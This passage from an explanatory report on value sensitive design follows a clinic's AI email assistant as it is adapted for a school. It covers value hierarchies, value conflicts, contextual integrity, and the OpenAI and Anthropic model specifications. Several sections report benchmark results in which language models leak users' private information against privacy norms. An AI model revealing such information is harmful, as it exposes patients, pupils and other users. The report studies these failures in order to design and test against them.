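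The most damaging mistake is to miss an entire group. Signs of this are that everyone interviewed already uses the system, that the same manager suggested them all, or that none of them has anything to lose from the system. The clinic's designer would have missed the patients who telephone if she had recruited through the website. Recording which groups were excluded and why makes such gaps easier to see, and an empty record probably means that nobody considered which groups were left out.

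Designers may also copy values from a list and present them as findings. The finding that patients value "privacy, autonomy and trust" could apply to almost any product. Designers should be able to connect each value with something a person said or did in that setting. The remark "Nobody else at home sees the reply" meets this standard, and it reveals a problem with shared email addresses that the word "privacy" would not. Interviews that confirm every value the team expected and add none are also suspicious.

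A team can study one setting carefully and then wrongly treat its findings as true everywhere. Kwon and colleagues avoided this mistake. They invited people of any religion to keep diaries, but all eight participants were Christians in their twenties, so the researchers present their findings as applying to Korean Christians. A conclusion about "users" or "patients" in general is a warning sign when all the evidence comes from one site.

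This danger will arise when the school adopts the clinic's assistant. Patients usually write about their own health, whereas parents write about their children, who may not know what their parents have said. A pupil may want to tell a teacher something without her parents finding out, and the school may have a duty to inform her parents or to protect her from them. The clinic found that nobody else at home should see a reply, but this doesn't help the school decide whether a parent should see its reply to a pupil. The school has to start again by describing the setting and listing the people affected.

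## Turning values into requirements and settling conflicts

The clinic's designer knows that patients with sensitive problems want attention from a person. A programmer can't build that without knowing what the software should do when a busy receptionist opens a draft. The designer has to turn each value into requirements that someone can build and test, and then decide what to do when the requirements conflict.

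### The value hierarchy

The value hierarchy is the best-known tool for turning values into requirements. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes its three levels: values, norms and design requirements. A norm defines what it means to respect or pursue a value in a given setting, and a requirement is specific enough to guide the design.

*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture, uses hen housing as an example. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

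Designers can read the hierarchy downwards to specify what a value requires in a particular case, or upwards to ask what each element is for. For example, the cage has a minimum floor area to give the hen living space, which in turn serves her welfare. By reading upwards, designers can also start from an existing product and work out which values its features serve, including values that nobody wrote down.

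Before specifying a value, a team has to decide what it means. Van de Poel treats this conceptualisation as largely independent of the setting. His example is a health app that should protect privacy:

- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time.
- If privacy means control, users need a way to decide who sees which data and to change their minds, and the database has to keep track of their decisions.
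- If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the team has to establish those expectations first and build them into the app.

Van de Poel's diagram goes straight from values to norms. The institute's account of the lecture recommends adding a fourth level for conceptualisation, so that designers do not skip the choice of how to define a value.

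The norms and requirements depend on the setting because nobody can deduce them from the value alone. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from the European digital farming project IoF2020, describes the step from one level to the next as translation. It translates autonomy into requirements to show users all their options, with information about each and its pros and cons. This might suit a farmer deciding when to irrigate a field, but reading three options with their pros and cons could make it harder for a patient in pain to decide what to do next.

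Each upward link is a claim that someone can dispute. Van de Poel notes that the norms for hens rest on a view among scientists who study animal behaviour that animals fare well when they can meet the needs they have in natural circumstances. A critic may question this standard, since we wouldn't call killing part of human welfare even if people in natural circumstances felt a need to kill. If welfare depends on how hens feel, it might be better to measure their stress than their floor space. A farmer can also meet the requirement without serving the value, because a hen with 450 square centimetres of floor space may still be miserable.

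Even a well-argued hierarchy does not show that the project is worth doing. Someone at the lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it.

### A hierarchy for the clinic

The clinic's designer works out what attention from a person requires of the assistant:

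| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Attention from a person |
| Conceptualisation | Someone at the clinic has read the message and understood it |
| Norm | A member of staff reads every message that mentions a symptom before the clinic replies |
| Requirement 1 | In a new sample of 200 messages that nurses have identified as mentioning a symptom, the assistant flags at least 196 |
| Requirement 2 | For at least 95% of flagged messages, staff have the full message open for 20 seconds or more before they send a reply |

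Both requirements are measurable, but the designer still has to justify the link between each one and the value it is meant to serve. She chose 20 seconds because nurses took about that long to read a typical message. But a receptionist can open a message and talk to a colleague for 20 seconds, so time on screen is only indirect evidence of reading. To check the link, the designer occasionally asks staff what a message said just after they have answered it. If they often can't remember, she needs a different requirement, even if the clinic meets this one every month.

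The first requirement allows the assistant to miss four messages in 200. That may be acceptable for messages about a mild rash, but not for messages from people who are suicidal, so the designer will need a stricter test for those. She records her reasons next to each number so that a nurse or patient can challenge them. Under the engineering standard IEEE 7000, teams also keep track of which value each requirement serves.

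She then takes a requirement that the managers have already written, that a draft must appear within five seconds, and traces it back to its purpose, which is to save staff time. No patient asked for it, so if it conflicts with careful flagging, she knows that relaxing it would mean giving up the managers' aim.

### Requirements for learned behaviour

The clinic's programmers can enforce the second requirement by disabling the send button for 20 seconds. They can't do the same for the first, because the assistant's ability to recognise symptoms comes from training. It may flag 198 of the 200 messages at release and only 180 a year later, for example because the supplier has replaced the language model or patients have started sending photographs instead of descriptions. If the clinic retrains the assistant on its staff's decisions, receptionists who dismiss flags when they are busy will teach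 it to flag fewer messages.

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra checks. To avoid bias, the designers exclude ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The network may still learn bias from unrepresentative data or from the past decisions of civil servants. Even without these sources of bias, it may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote.

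Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network. They suggest training the network to be fair as well as to detect fraud, which would make bias less likely. The office could also compare the groups of people it selects, but it would need to know their ethnicity, which it has removed from the data.

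The paper mainly addresses systems that keep learning while in use. Many language models do not, because their developers release a fixed version after training. A fixed model can still stop meeting a requirement when its supplier updates it or people start to use it differently, so the clinic has to repeat its tests in either case.

### When a system embodies a value

In 2020 van de Poel proposed an account of what it takes for an AI system to embody a value, which Johnson and Verdicchio later criticised. He first defined the idea for ordinary objects: an object embodies a value if it was designed for that value and if, because of this, using it properly helps to achieve the value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being,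 even if its designers intended it to.

This definition separates the values a system embodies from those its designers intend and those it realises in practice. A single fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car fails to embody safety, because the cause may have been misuse or exceptional circumstances. The definition is also meant to let people assess a system before it harms anyone.

Unintended effects are harder to handle. A recommender system may regularly trap people in filter bubbles even if its designers only wanted to serve customers. By van de Poel's definition, the system doesn't embody untruth or disrespect, because nobody designed it to promote them. He replies that if such effects keep occurring, designers have a duty to redesign the system for the opposite values, and until they do, the system fails to embody those values. This keeps the definition consistent, but evaluators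 should give regular harm the same attention whether or not anyone intended it.

An AI system also includes more than a model. Van de Poel lists five components, which are easy to identify at the clinic:

- Technical artefacts: the computers and the email software.
- Human agents: the receptionists, nurses and doctors.
- Institutions, meaning the rules and customs people follow: the nurses' custom of telephoning with bad news.
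- Artificial agents, which act on their own and adapt: the assistant, if the clinic keeps retraining it.
- Technical norms, meaning rules in code that govern artificial agents: the rule that the assistant may never send a reply itself.

A system can embody a value even if designers built only some of its components for that value, provided those components are why the system serves it. An adaptive component can also "disembody" a value by changing until it no longer serves that value. Van de Poel therefore recommends continual monitoring and redesign, and suggests fixing some technical norms so that the system can't alter them. At the clinic, the rule against sending replies would stay in place through any retraining, but it would not make staff read the messages, so the clinic would still depend on the flags and on its receptionists.

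Some researchers want AI systems to be able to reason about morality, which might help them uphold a value in unexpected circumstances. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this ability may well produce more unintended consequences.

### VSD adapted for AI

Umbrello and van de Poel propose a version of VSD for AI with four phases, which a team repeats as often as necessary.

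In the first phase, the team analyses the setting. In the second, it identifies values from three sources. The values the system should promote come from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. The values the system must respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from the European Union's expert group on AI. The rest come from the setting and its stakeholders.

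In the third phase, the team turns the values into requirements. Values to promote usually become criteria, which the design should meet as far as possible, and values to respect become constraints, which any acceptable design must meet. If the clinic treats prompt replies as a criterion and flagging symptoms as a constraint, the team can't make the assistant faster by letting it miss more symptoms.

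In the fourth phase, prototyping, the team tests the system first on a small scale and then in larger trials. Because AI systems can change after release, Umbrello and van de Poel extend this phase over the system's whole life.

To connect general values with requirements, they use seven principles for socially beneficial AI that Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues had developed. The principles occupy the middle level of the value hierarchy, as norms:

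- Falsifiability and incremental deployment: state requirements in a form that tests could show the system to have failed, and release it in stages.
- Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors: stop people from gaming the data on which the system bases its decisions.
- Receiver-contextualised intervention: take account of users' abilities and goals when deciding how the system should intervene, and give them a choice.
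- Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes: be open about what the system is for, and explain it in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation.
- Privacy protection and data subject consent: respect the wishes of the people whose data the system uses.
- Situational fairness: remove variables from the data that are irrelevant to the outcome, along with any proxies for them.
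- Human-friendly semanticisation: do not let automation replace or narrow people's own ways of making sense of things.

The principles vary in how much they help a designer. The first leads directly to a test such as the one with 200 messages. The last is so general that two teams could agree on it and build quite different systems. Umbrello and van de Poel add that the principles sometimes rule out a machine-learning technique.

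Umbrello and van de Poel's only worked example is Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute introduced in April 2020. Users shared data such as their heart rate, sleep and postcode to help researchers estimate where COVID-19 was spreading. Umbrello and van de Poel start from the prevention of harm and use the principles on privacy and fairness to derive technical requirements. They observe that the app replaced names with pseudonyms, but that someone might still be able to identify users.

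The app already existed when they applied the method, so the method did not influence any design decision. They also call it a contact-tracing app, but it did not record who had met whom, and some of the risks they discuss, such as users switching off their phones to conceal contacts, apply to a different kind of app. The example shows how to classify an app's ethical problems, but it can't show that the four phases lead to a better system.

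Haiyi Zhu and colleagues took a related method further in 2018 with an algorithm that suggests new members to Wikipedia's volunteer projects. They consulted project organisers during the design and then tested the algorithm with them. But there is still no established way to verify the result of such work. One research question in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, by Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, is how to implement public values in AI systems in the public domain and validate them.

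### Whose values the design should build in

A team could write good requirements for every value it found and still be unable to build a system that satisfies everyone. The developers of UrbanSim, a city simulation that Friedman and colleagues describe, reduced this problem by separating values they supported for everyone, such as fairness and the democratic process, from values that only some residents held, such as walkable neighbourhoods.

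The developers built the first kind of value into how the simulation works and how they document it. For the second kind, they provided indicators that measure how a proposed policy would affect the city over the coming decades, without building in a judgment about which values are right. A resident who cares about the countryside can check how much rural land would remain, and a business owner can check how much land would be available for building.

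This neutrality is limited and itself rests on a value. The developers did not take sides between residents because they were committed to democratic debate, a value that someone who thinks experts should do the planning might reject. The choice of indicators can also favour one side. If nobody knows how to calculate how friendly a neighbourhood feels, people who care about this will have no figure to bring to the debate.

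The clinic can't copy UrbanSim completely, because a simulation only informs a decision, whereas the assistant's drafts go to patients. But the designer can use the same distinction. She commits the clinic to confidentiality for everyone, even if most patients say they don't mind who reads their messages. She leaves the style of the replies open, because some patients like a warm, chatty reply and others want two lines.

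### Conflicts between values

Van de Poel separates conflicts between two values from conflicts between people, and describes four strategies for the first kind. A team can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. It can respecify a value by looking for another adequate way to put it into practice. Or it can invent something that avoids the conflict.

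Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* gives a Dutch example of using invention to settle a conflict. Engineers first planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, with a dam to protect the land behind it. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which made the area safe and kept the water salty. Some conflict remained, because the barrier weakened the tides and the tidal flats behind it have been eroding.

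At the clinic, replying promptly conflicts with giving each message human attention, because staff can't read every message carefully on a Monday and also answer them all that day. To weigh the two on a common scale, the designer would have to say how many hours of delay are as bad as one overlooked symptom. Setting a minimum for each would avoid this comparison, but there might be no design that meets both with the current staff.

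Respecification looks more promising. Patients had said that a prompt reply meant a same-day answer, but the ones who telephoned were those who had heard nothing by the next morning. They may mainly have wanted to know that the clinic had their message. If so, a nurse who has read it could send a short note the same day and a full answer on Tuesday. The designer has to ask patients whether this would satisfy them, because otherwise she might be redefining "prompt" to suit the clinic.

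People may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or how to specify it. Van de Poel suggests having each group draw its own value hierarchy to find out where they disagree. If the nurses and managers both want patients to receive attention, but the managers think ten seconds of reading is enough, they can settle the matter by timing some people as they read. Timing won't resolve the disagreement if the managers think attention matters less than cost.

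### Value dams and flows

VSD has its own method, called value dams and flows, for conflicts between people. Jessica Miller, Friedman and two colleagues introduced it in 2007 in a study of groupware (software for shared work) that a large company was developing to help its software engineers share knowledge. Such a system can make it easier to find help, but a record of who asked what can affect people's privacy and reputation. The researchers asked employees about possible features and policies before settling the design.

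A value dam is a feature or policy that some people, even just a few, strongly oppose. A value flow is one that most people would like. Designers should avoid dams and usually include flows. Giving priority to strong objections makes sense for groupware, because people who object strongly may refuse to use it, which makes it less useful to their colleagues too.

To apply the method, a team has to decide what share of people must strongly object to a feature to make it a dam, and what share must favour it to make it a flow. Suppose the clinic's designer chooses at least 10% for a dam and at least 50% for a flow. She then asks 40 staff and patients whether the assistant should answer messages about appointments by itself at night. Of these, 24 are in favour, 6 strongly object and 10 have no strong view. The feature is a flow because 60% favour it, and a dam because 15% strongly object. The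 objection takes priority, so the designer leaves the feature out.

The result depends heavily on the 10% threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the same answers would have allowed the feature. The result also depends on who is asked. If the designer had also asked 30 receptionists who did not object, the six objectors would have made up less than 9% of the 70 people asked, and there would have been no dam.

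The threshold is a judgment about how much opposition should be enough to block something that benefits others, so no statistical rule can supply it. The managers want to save staff time, so they should not set it alone, and nobody should set it after seeing the answers. The designer could ask representatives of patients and staff to agree on it beforehand. They might choose a lower threshold for features that could expose someone's diagnosis than for features that only annoy people.

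A single threshold for everyone also works against small groups. With a threshold of 10%, four out of 40 people must object to create a dam. If only three of the 40 share an email address with a partner, their objections alone would not block automatic replies, even if all three objected. The designer can avoid this by calculating the percentages separately for each group, but then the choice of groups matters as much as the threshold.

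### Voting with models of people's views

AI designers have also tried letting people vote through models of their views. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a framework they had tried with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or other donor has surplus food, the charity chooses an organisation to receive it and a volunteer delivers it. Sending the food to the nearest organisation saves time, but sending it further may help people in greater need.

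Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then decided whether those rules or the program's model represented them better.

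For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher it appears in each ranking. Participants also weighted each group's votes, giving the most weight to the charity's own staff. A dispatcher sees the highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants were confident the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part made the procedure seem fairer to them. The work also helped the charity notice inconsistencies in its earlier decisions. When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it favoured recipients in poorer areas than those the dispatchers had chosen, without making journeys longer. This is encouraging, but it shows only what the algorithm would have recommended, not what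 happened when the charity used it. There were also few participants, and they had volunteered a good deal of their time.

A vote among the people the clinic surveyed would reverse the result. Even if all ten people without a strong view sided with the objectors, automatic replies would win by 24 to 16. A ranking records that someone prefers one option to another, but not that she finds the other intolerable. Dams and flows capture strong objections, but don't show how many people lose a benefit because of those objections.

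The models hide other choices too. Participants could weigh only the features the researchers had included, so a concern with no corresponding feature could not affect the outcome. The people who eat the donated food were not a separate voting group, although they have more at stake than the donors. The weights given to the groups reflect a judgment about power, just as the threshold for a dam does, but they are harder to notice once the system produces a single ranked list.

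Neither method requires people to give reasons. A person who opposes a feature out of prejudice counts towards a dam as much as one who fears for her safety, and a model can accurately reproduce an unfair preference. Van de Poel also discusses deliberation, in which people examine each other's reasons and may reach what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where they agree on the requirements but still disagree about the values behind them. But he warns that negotiated compromises can favour powerful groups and neglect less visible ones. A receptionist may also be just as reluctant to contradict her manager in a discussion about values.

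The clinic's designer therefore talks separately to the six people who objected to automatic replies. Four of them share an email address with someone at home and fear that a reply about an appointment would reveal which specialist they are seeing. The other two do not want software to answer them at all. The designer proposes sending automatic replies only to patients who ask for them, with no mention of the specialist, and asks all 40 people about this version before anyone builds it.

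## Making an AI system respond to the setting it is used in

The clinic's requirements rest on what people expect of a clinic. When the school adopts the assistant, the same language model will draft replies to pupils and parents. AI developers commonly train one general-purpose model that thousands of organisations use in different settings. The model can tell these settings apart only by the organisations' instructions and the messages it receives. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. It rarely has information about the user's full situation or about safeguards outside the model.

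To suit a setting, the assistant has to recognise it, identify the norms that hold there, and act on them. It can fail at one of these and succeed at the others. If the school copies the clinic's instructions and forgets to change the word "patients", the assistant may treat a worried father as a patient asking about himself. Even with that word corrected, it may treat anything a child tells a teacher as open to the child's parents. Or it may correctly say that a pupil's health should not be disclosed to her parents, and then mention her health in a letter home. Changing a line of the instructions can correct the first mistake, and adding a list of the school's rules can correct the second, but the third can persist even when the instructions are complete.

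The setting can also change while the system is running. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles found in a search that ended in November 2023. They distinguish three speeds of change. A society's values shift over years, decades or centuries. A system's stakeholders, and what they want, change faster. The setting can change between one decision and the next. For example, a care robot may need to treat a patient, a nurse and a visiting relative differently, and may have to adjust in the time it takes to move between rooms.

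The reviewers inferred these speeds from the literature, and nobody has measured them. But the point holds at the clinic's front desk, where one message may come from a patient and the next from a son writing on behalf of his mother. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that designers can't program every setting in advance, so a system needs some way to learn about its setting as it works.

### Privacy as contextual integrity

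Privacy has the most developed theory of how norms depend on the setting. Helen Nissenbaum set out this theory, called contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and a later book. In her theory, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it. A patient can therefore tell her doctor even sensitive information without losing privacy.

Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters:

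- Sender: who passes the information on.
- Recipient: who gets it.
- Subject: whom it is about.
- Type of information: for example a diagnosis, a grade or a home address.
- Condition of transfer, which she calls the transmission principle: the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it.

A norm that leaves out one of these is hard to apply. For example, a programmer can't use the rule "health information is private" to decide whether a nurse may tell a doctor about a patient's asthma.

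Suppose a clinic and a school both use an AI assistant to draft replies, and a 16-year-old girl writes, "I've been having panic attacks. Can I come on Thursday instead of Tuesday?" At the clinic she is asking about an appointment, and at the school she is asking about an oral exam. The assistant drafts the same reply for both, "I'm sorry to hear about the panic attacks. Thursday is fine." The clinic sends the reply to the girl's own address, but the school's software automatically copies every reply to her parents.

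| Parameter | Clinic | School |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A receptionist | A teacher |
| Recipient | The girl | The girl and her parents |
| Subject | The girl | The girl |
| Type of information | Her panic attacks | Her panic attacks |
| Condition of transfer | She wrote in confidence | She wrote in confidence |

The sender and recipient rows differ, so the designer changes them one at a time. If a teacher sent the reply to the girl alone, nobody would object. If the clinic copied it to her parents, she would have the same complaint as at the school. Whether the reply is acceptable therefore depends on who receives it rather than who sends it. At the school, the assistant could write only that Thursday is fine.

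Changing other details of the case would change the verdict again. The original draft might be acceptable if the girl had agreed that her parents could read the teacher's replies, because the condition of transfer would be different. If she had written that she was thinking of harming herself, the type of information would be different, and the school might have a duty to tell someone even if she objected.

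The designer can use the parameters to work out what to ask, but she still has to find out the norms themselves. This means asking pupils, parents and teachers what they expect a teacher to pass on, and checking what the law requires a teacher to pass on.

### How well models follow privacy norms

Early tests asked models to judge short invented scenarios. In one of these, *ConfAIde* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not have. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which extends such tests to images, contrasts scenario tests with tests based on laws on health privacy, data protection and children's data. Laws give testers clearer correct answers, but they leave out much of what people expect of each other, such as not mentioning a friend's drinking problem in a party invitation.

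A model that judges a scenario correctly may still act badly. Yijia Shao and colleagues showed this in 2024 with *PrivacyLens*. They first asked models whether sharing something would be acceptable, then gave them a task, such as writing an email, with the sensitive material in view. GPT-4 leaked information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

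In 2025, *Privacy in Action*, by Shouju Wang and colleagues, tested a remedy that required the model to list each flow of information a task might involve, and decide whether to allow it, before writing anything. This reduced leaks from 33% to 8% of cases with GPT-4o, and from 36% to 7% with DeepSeek-R1, without making the models less helpful. Because the same models did much better once they had to check, much of the original failure must have been a failure to apply norms they could already state. But when the researchers moved the scenarios into working software tools, the risk of leaks was substantially higher than in the static version.

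Long-term memory makes it harder for a model to respond to its setting, since it may learn a fact in one setting and recall it in another. *CIMemories*, another study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested models on invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each. Some of these attributes were necessary for a given task, and others were inappropriate to reveal. The worst model improperly revealed up to 69% of attributes, and models with fewer leaks often left out information the task needed.

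GPT-5 violated the norms for only 0.1% of attributes after one task, but for 9.6% after 40. Some increase is expected because each task is another chance to reveal something, but real users face the same accumulation. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, since they tended to share everything or nothing. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the percentages may be out of date. Repeating each prompt is still useful, because a clinic that tried each message only once would underestimate the leaks.

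The latest tests examine agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks for a user. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces *AgentCIBench*, in which agents carry information between several applications on a screen. Nobody attacks the agent or tries to trick it. To succeed, it has to share what the task requires and withhold what would be inappropriate to share, so an agent that refuses to share anything also fails. *AgentCIScope* and *AgentPrivArena* (both October 2026) also evaluate agents.

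These tests measure whether a model agrees with answers that researchers, lawmakers or annotators produced, mostly for cases about fictional people. A model that passed them all could still misjudge what pupils at a particular school expect their teachers to keep confidential.

### Values that models express in use

Tests with fixed scenarios can't show which values a model expresses in ordinary conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on fact.

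To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. They defined an AI value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response, and looked for both values Claude stated and values its advice implied. For instance, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, they counted that as "personal agency". This definition is much looser than VSD's. The ten most common values are mostly about the quality of a service, such as helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

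The study found 3,307 values, most of them rare. To find out which values were associated with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often each pairing occurred with how often it would have occurred if values and tasks were unrelated. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in health care and as "learner autonomy" in education. This difference matters when an assistant is moved from a clinic to a school.

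Claude's values also varied with those of users. It often expressed authenticity when users did, but countered deception with honesty. It strongly resisted users, by refusing or arguing for opposing values, in 3.0% of conversations.

Human reviewers thought the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. However, Claude was both the subject of the study and the main reader, so it could have overlooked values it takes for granted, and a reviewer checking the list might not notice what was missing. The study also can't show that the task caused the difference. People who want relationship advice write differently from people who want help with history, and the researchers didn't give Claude the same request in two settings.

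### Adaptation and instability

In *Stick to your role!* (2024), Grgur Kovač and colleagues gave 21 language models the same questionnaire, based on Schwartz's ten basic values, after simulated conversations on various topics. The topics were unrelated to the questions, so a model with stable values should have answered similarly each time. Some model families, such as Mistral's, were more stable than others, such as Llama 2. When the researchers told the models to play particular characters, the characters' ranking on a given value changed with the topic. A character who cared more about tradition than another after a conversation about chess might care less about it after a conversation about grammar. Longer conversations made the rankings less stable.

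Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang reached a more favourable result in the same year, using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models answered fairly consistently when the researchers reworded or translated a question, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The two studies are compatible, since a model may answer consistently when it isn't playing a character and still play one badly.

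In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined claims about which culture a model resembles. They found that the results depended heavily on question format, and that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others. Telling a model to answer from a given culture's perspective also had erratic effects, so a company that relied on such an instruction to adapt its product to Brazil or Japan could not be confident of how the model would answer.

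A change in a model's behaviour is adaptation if the people in the setting would accept the difference in circumstances as a reason for it. It is instability if nothing changed except the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or random variation between runs. The amount of change doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a school assistant that leaves out a sentence because a parent will read the reply has adapted well, but it would be too unreliable to use if it left out the same sentence on alternate days.

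The clinic's designer, whom the school has hired, tests for both. She takes 40 messages that mention a health problem and would make sense in either place, and has the assistant answer them with the clinic's instructions and then the school's. Under the school's, 36 drafts leave out the health problem. She then runs each message four more times, and five of those 36 messages produce at least one draft that mentions it, so only 31 of the 40 are reliably right. If she had run each message only once, she would have measured a success rate of 90% instead of 78%.

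### Who decides what varies

The assistant's behaviour at the school will depend on decisions by the model's developer, the school and individual users. Anthropic calls an organisation that builds a product on a model the operator, while OpenAI calls it the developer. This report uses "operator" for both companies' models, because "developer" could also mean the firm that trains them.

| Means of control | Fixed centrally | Left to the setting |
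|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour specification | Limits, defaults and whose instructions take priority | Purpose, tone and most rules of the particular place |
| Operator's instructions | One organisation's rules for all its users | What staff and users ask for in a particular case |
| User settings and memory | Which settings exist and what the model may remember | Each person's preferences |
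| Models trained for several populations | Which populations exist and whose opinions represent them | Which version a person gets |

A behaviour specification is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists the new version's five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

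Under the Spec, operators and users can't override the hard rules, which mainly concern serious harm, illegality and the order of authority. These rules include additional safeguards for users under 18, and OpenAI clarified its principles on relationships between AI and teenagers in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The other rules are defaults. Operators and users must explicitly ask to change defaults about truthfulness and objectivity, but the model may adjust its tone or format in response to hints. The school could tell the assistant to be brief, for example, but it could not remove the safeguards for teenagers. Those safeguards will help only if the model can tell that the user is a teenager, which is again a problem of recognising the setting.

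A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use memories and other context. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of its examples. In one, a user who has told ChatGPT privately that she is pregnant asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. In the other, a user wants a birthday invitation for Leo, a friend who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning that Leo is sober.

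One example in the Spec shows how hard contextual integrity is to apply. A user asks for chicken pad Thai, and the model finds an old order in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, the model should ask before adding a note about the allergy, and adding it without asking fails to respect contextual integrity. Yet customers normally tell restaurants about allergies, and this user had already told one. Of Nissenbaum's parameters, only the condition of transfer is in doubt, because the user did not authorise this particular disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the example poorly chosen because someone with such an allergy would be unlikely to order a dish that usually contains peanuts. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

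The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's instructions much as a new employee would follow a manager's, without being given a reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Operators can restrict or extend what Claude does by default, but they can't make it work against its users. For instance, it should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. A few absolute prohibitions apply in every setting.

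OpenAI and Anthropic both set minimum standards themselves and let operators adapt the rest. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to check whether a model broke a rule, while Anthropic's may work better in situations that no rule covers. There is little direct evidence on which approach works better when a product moves to a new setting.

A specification also describes how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with an earlier Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to measuring old models against newer rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents and found that compliance differed by up to 20 percentage points between developers. Infobae's *ChatGPT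 ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the October version either.

Of the four means, only the operator's instructions can describe the school directly. The designer writes that the assistant works for a secondary school, that most pupils are between 11 and 18, that parents may read replies, and that any message about danger goes to the member of staff responsible for child protection. These instructions deal with recognition and knowledge. The assistant still mishandled nine of the 40 test messages at least once, so she also has the software changed so that parents are copied into replies to pupils only if a teacher adds them. This prevents automatic copies from revealing a health problem to parents, whatever the assistant writes.

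User settings work best for preferences that affect only the user. OpenAI has removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks style should depend on each person's language, culture and tastes. According to Infobae, a model comparing job offers may also use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user those assumptions and lets them make corrections. At the school, however, a father's preference for full information conflicts with his daughter's wish for privacy, and a setting in his account can't settle whose preference should count.

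Some researchers train models on the opinions of several populations. In 2024 Cheng Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for nine cultures, starting from answers to 50 questions in the World Values Survey. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the responses of 21 leading models. Models are usually trained on people's choices between a model's answers, and if those answers are too similar, the choices can't show how people's preferences differ.

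Training on more varied opinions could give a model a wider range of answers to draw on, but it wouldn't teach an assistant how to behave differently at a school than at a clinic serving the same town. The same woman, with the same cultural background, can want her doctor to write to her frankly about her son's depression and not want his teacher to do so.

### How adapting can go wrong

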